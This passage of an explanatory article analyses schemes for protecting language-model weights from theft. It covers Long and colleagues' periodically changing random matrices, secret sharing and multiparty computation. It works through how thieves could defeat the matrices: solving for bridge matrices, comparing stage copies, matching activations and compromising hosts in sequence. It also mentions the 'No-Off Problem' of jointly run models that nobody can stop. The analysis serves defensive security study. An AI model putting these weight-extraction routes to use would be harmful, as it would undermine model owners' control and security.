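| 1 | 2 1 / 1 1 | 4 3 / 10 7 | −1 −1 / 3 2 | 5 2 / 11 4 |
| 2 | 1 1 / 0 1 | 4 7 / 10 17 | −4 −3 / 3 2 | 5 2 / 11 4 |
| 3 | 1 0 / 2 1 | 18 7 / 44 17 | −4 −3 / 11 8 | 5 2 / 11 4 |

A thief who combines the first stage from period 1 with the second stage from period 3 gets the wrong result, 17 12 / 37 26. To make the two stages fit together, the thief needs the product of the random matrices from periods 2 and 3, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. A machine that held the second stage in period 3 could have kept that period's random matrix instead of deleting it, but it never saw the one from period 2. If the two copies came from consecutive periods, the thief would need only one random matrix and would have it. The protocol therefore makes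 new participants wait two periods before they get a stage.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have connections that carry a running total past each layer. The total now arrives at a layer in a form set by the random matrices at the layer's input and must leave in a form set by those at its output. Long and colleagues therefore add a matrix to each connection to convert the total from one form to the other. This matrix depends on the boundaries on both sides, so a stage has to match both of its neighbours at once.

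### The new odds

A thief can convert a stage by one period in either direction, using a random matrix kept from that period. All the stages must therefore come from three consecutive periods, and T periods contain T − 2 such runs. The chance of success falls to about

(T − 2) × [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S.

With the same values as before, this chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ after 100 periods, instead of 0.999. If a period lasts 30 seconds, as in the tests, a year has about a million periods, and the chance after a year is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

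These odds depend heavily on the layout, however. The next table gives the chances over 100 periods for some other cases.

| Stages | Replicas | Attacker's share of machines | Chance without the random matrices | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 1% | 0.999 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 32 | 10 | 5% | Almost 1 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 100 | 1% | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | Almost 1 | 0.36 |

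Long and colleagues say the number of replicas has to stay small, and they expect between 3 and 100. In this example, the protection disappears at 100 replicas. It is also weak for a model with only four stages, and some of the serving replicas described earlier have only four hosts.

### What the tests measured

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds of random matrices to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32 bits per weight, but with 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. To prevent this, each machine can keep a more precise copy of its stage on disk, apply the random matrices to that copy, and load a rounded version onto the GPU.

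The team mainly used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. Matrices that stretch some directions more than others can make rounding errors grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

For the 1-billion-weight model, with a new round every 30 seconds, the method added about 3 percent to response time, 10 percent to GPU memory use and 0.1 percent to network traffic. It added 1.6 percent to training time. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained this way finished with an error within 0.01 of that from ordinary training. Training does need an optimizer whose records can be converted along with the weights, and the team used one called Muon. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps averages of squared gradients, which lose the plus and minus signs needed for the conversion.

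The team also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched stages by training. They treated every layer of the 1-billion-weight Llama as a stage and joined layers from different periods. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as an untrained model. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to that perplexity. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80 percent.

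The thief in this test had every weight, yet repairing the model took a larger share of the original training than replacing a missing layer often did in DeepMind's model-completion tests. But the 60 percent figure comes from ordinary fine-tuning. A thief could instead leave the stolen weights alone and train only the missing bridge matrices, an attack that Long and colleagues do not report trying. Only one matrix is missing at each boundary, and in this model it has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4 million numbers, which is less than half a percent of the weights. Training the matrices would probably also be easier with three mismatched boundaries than with one at every layer.

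All the experiments simulated the participants on a single machine, so delays on a real network could be larger. The experiments also left out side channels such as timing. The security analysis assumes that most participants are honest, and the design does not protect against someone who holds all the stages at once.

### Lining the stages up again

During serving, a thief may not need all the stages from the same three periods. The weights then change only through the random matrices, so the thief can compare two copies of one stage from different periods to work out what changed between them. In the example, a thief with the first stage from periods 1 and 3 can solve for the bridge matrix, which is 3 1 / 2 1. A thief who has stages 1 and 2 from one period, and stages 2 and 3 from a much later one, can use the two copies of stage 2 to work out how both of its boundaries changed, which is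 enough to make all three stages fit.

By this reasoning, the thief only needs to have held each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time at some point. Long and colleagues give the odds for that condition, but only for networks without the connections that carry a running total:

(1 − (1 − q²)^(T − 2))^(S − 1), where q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R).

Here q is the chance of getting a given stage within three consecutive periods. With 32 stages, 10 replicas and 1 percent of the machines, the result after 100 periods is about 0.97. If the comparison of copies works as well on real transformers as the algebra suggests, 0.97 is closer to the true risk during serving than 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ is. During training the comparison would be less exact, because the weights also change for other reasons.

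Other rules in the protocol would slow such a thief. Each machine keeps the stage it first receives, and the next free position goes to the machine that has waited longest, so an attacker who leaves and rejoins is unlikely to get the neighbouring stage soon.

A thief can also find a bridge matrix from activations, by recording the same data as it crosses a boundary in two periods and solving for the matrix that connects the two versions. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because different data arrives each time and the protocol could detect forged activations sent to get around this. But in a public service, the thief can also be a customer and submit the same text twice. For the 1-billion-weight Llama, the text would need at least 2,048 tokens, and the thief would have to be at the right boundary both times and recognise the request among everyone else's.

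### Secret sharing and its cost

Long and colleagues rejected cryptographic protection as too expensive for large models, but it gives a much stronger guarantee. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret number into shares so that any k of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. For k = 2, choose a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the secret, and give each person one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x, the first three people get 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone can draw a line through any secret at all. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so a share does not even hint at the secret's size.)

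With ordinary sharding, a thief who compromises three of four pipeline hosts gets about three quarters of the weights. The same is true of Unextractable Protocol Models if the three stages come from the same period.

Shares of a secret can also leak one at a time over months. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues proposed refreshing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example, the participants add a random line through zero, such as 5x. The shares become 15, 23 and 31, and the line becomes 7 + 8x, which still meets the axis at 7. A thief who combines the first person's old share (10) with the second person's new one (23) gets −3 instead of 7. This resembles the changing weights of Unextractable Protocol Models, but here a thief who steals k − 1 shares in every period learns nothing about the secret, even by comparing old and new shares.

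Secret sharing protects stored weights, but a host has to compute with them. Multiparty computation lets several servers do this without combining their shares. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes a common version in which the owner splits each matrix into random-looking matrices, one per server, that add up to the original. The weights stay secret as long as at least one server remains uncompromised.

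To multiply a hidden input X by hidden weights Y, the servers use random matrices A and B and their product C, which they prepared earlier and also hold only as shares. They reveal the differences E = X − A and F = Y − B, which look random because nobody knows A or B. Each server can then calculate its share of the answer from

XY = C + EB + AF + EF.

Each share is as large as the original matrix, so adding servers does not reduce the memory each one needs. Tang and colleagues use 64-bit numbers, so a share of Llama 3 405B would take 3.2 terabytes on every server, four times as much as the complete model in its ordinary 16-bit form.

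Multiparty computation is also very slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 cryptographic systems for running transformers and found none tested on a model with more than 13 billion weights. They estimate that a 70-billion-weight model would need minutes to hours of computation per token. Other recent figures are similarly discouraging:

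- According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system with three servers took about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model.
- *EncFormer* (2026) reports that a combination of encryption and multiparty computation ran small models about 30,000 times slower than normal.
- Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, needed only 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but each run also used up 160 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. Their system hides users' prompts and by default treats the weights as public, so hiding the weights as well would probably cost more.

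Disguises that require less computation have proved much weaker. The attack by Zhou and colleagues gave a thief nearly as much as undisguised weights would have. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers working weights from systems that rely on shuffling.

Long and colleagues favour orthogonal matrices, but *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) explains that if a related model is public, an attacker can estimate the hidden matrix by aligning the disguised weights with the public ones. A company that fine-tuned an open model would probably gain little from this method.

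### What carries over to a company's cluster

In a company's cluster, hosts seldom change place, and an intruder can keep control of one host while breaking into the next, until the compromised hosts cover every stage. The random matrices then offer no protection. The assumption of an honest majority is also weaker, because the same administrators control all the machines.

The method may add little protection even if the operator regularly removes intruders by reinstalling the hosts. Suppose a thief breaks into one host a day in a cluster that serves a finished model in 16 stages, the same number used to train Llama 3 405B. At the end of each week, the operator reinstalls every host and applies new random matrices. Without those matrices, the thief would have all 16 stages after 16 days, because the stolen copies remain valid. With them, the thief could take stages 1 to 7 in the first week,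 7 to 13 in the second and 13 to 16 in the third. The two copies of stages 7 and 13 would connect the three sets, so the theft would take 18 days instead of 16.

The method would do more against thieves who get unrelated fragments, such as one stage from a discarded drive and another from a backup made months later. These thieves would have only one copy of each stage, so they couldn't compare copies of the same stage.

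The method also requires pipeline parallelism. With tensor parallelism, every host works on every layer and would have to receive all the random matrices. The same applies to expert parallelism if every host keeps a copy of the attention weights. An intruder on one host could then record every change and use those records to convert any weights later obtained from other hosts.

The biggest difference is that a company keeps a complete checkpoint, and changing the weights on the serving hosts does not protect that file.

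Having no complete copy of the model also creates risks. Long and colleagues warn that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model and publish measurements of its behaviour. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) had earlier called the inability of any one party to stop a jointly trained model the "No-Off Problem", though he argued that openness and shared control would still lower the overall risk. By contrast, a company that runs its own cluster can switch it off, and can examine the model because it has the checkpoint.

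Secret sharing could protect that checkpoint with little overhead if the company applied it to the encryption key instead of the weights. A typical key has 256 bits, so the shares are tiny, and the servers don't have to compute with them while serving the model. The company could give shares to five people or devices, require any three to unlock the file, and refresh the shares every month. A thief would have to obtain three shares within the same month.

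The protection ends when the three holders of key shares rebuild the key, because the machine that receives it can read whatever the key unlocks. If the company gave each shard its own key and split each key into shares, restarting one host would expose only that host's part of the model.
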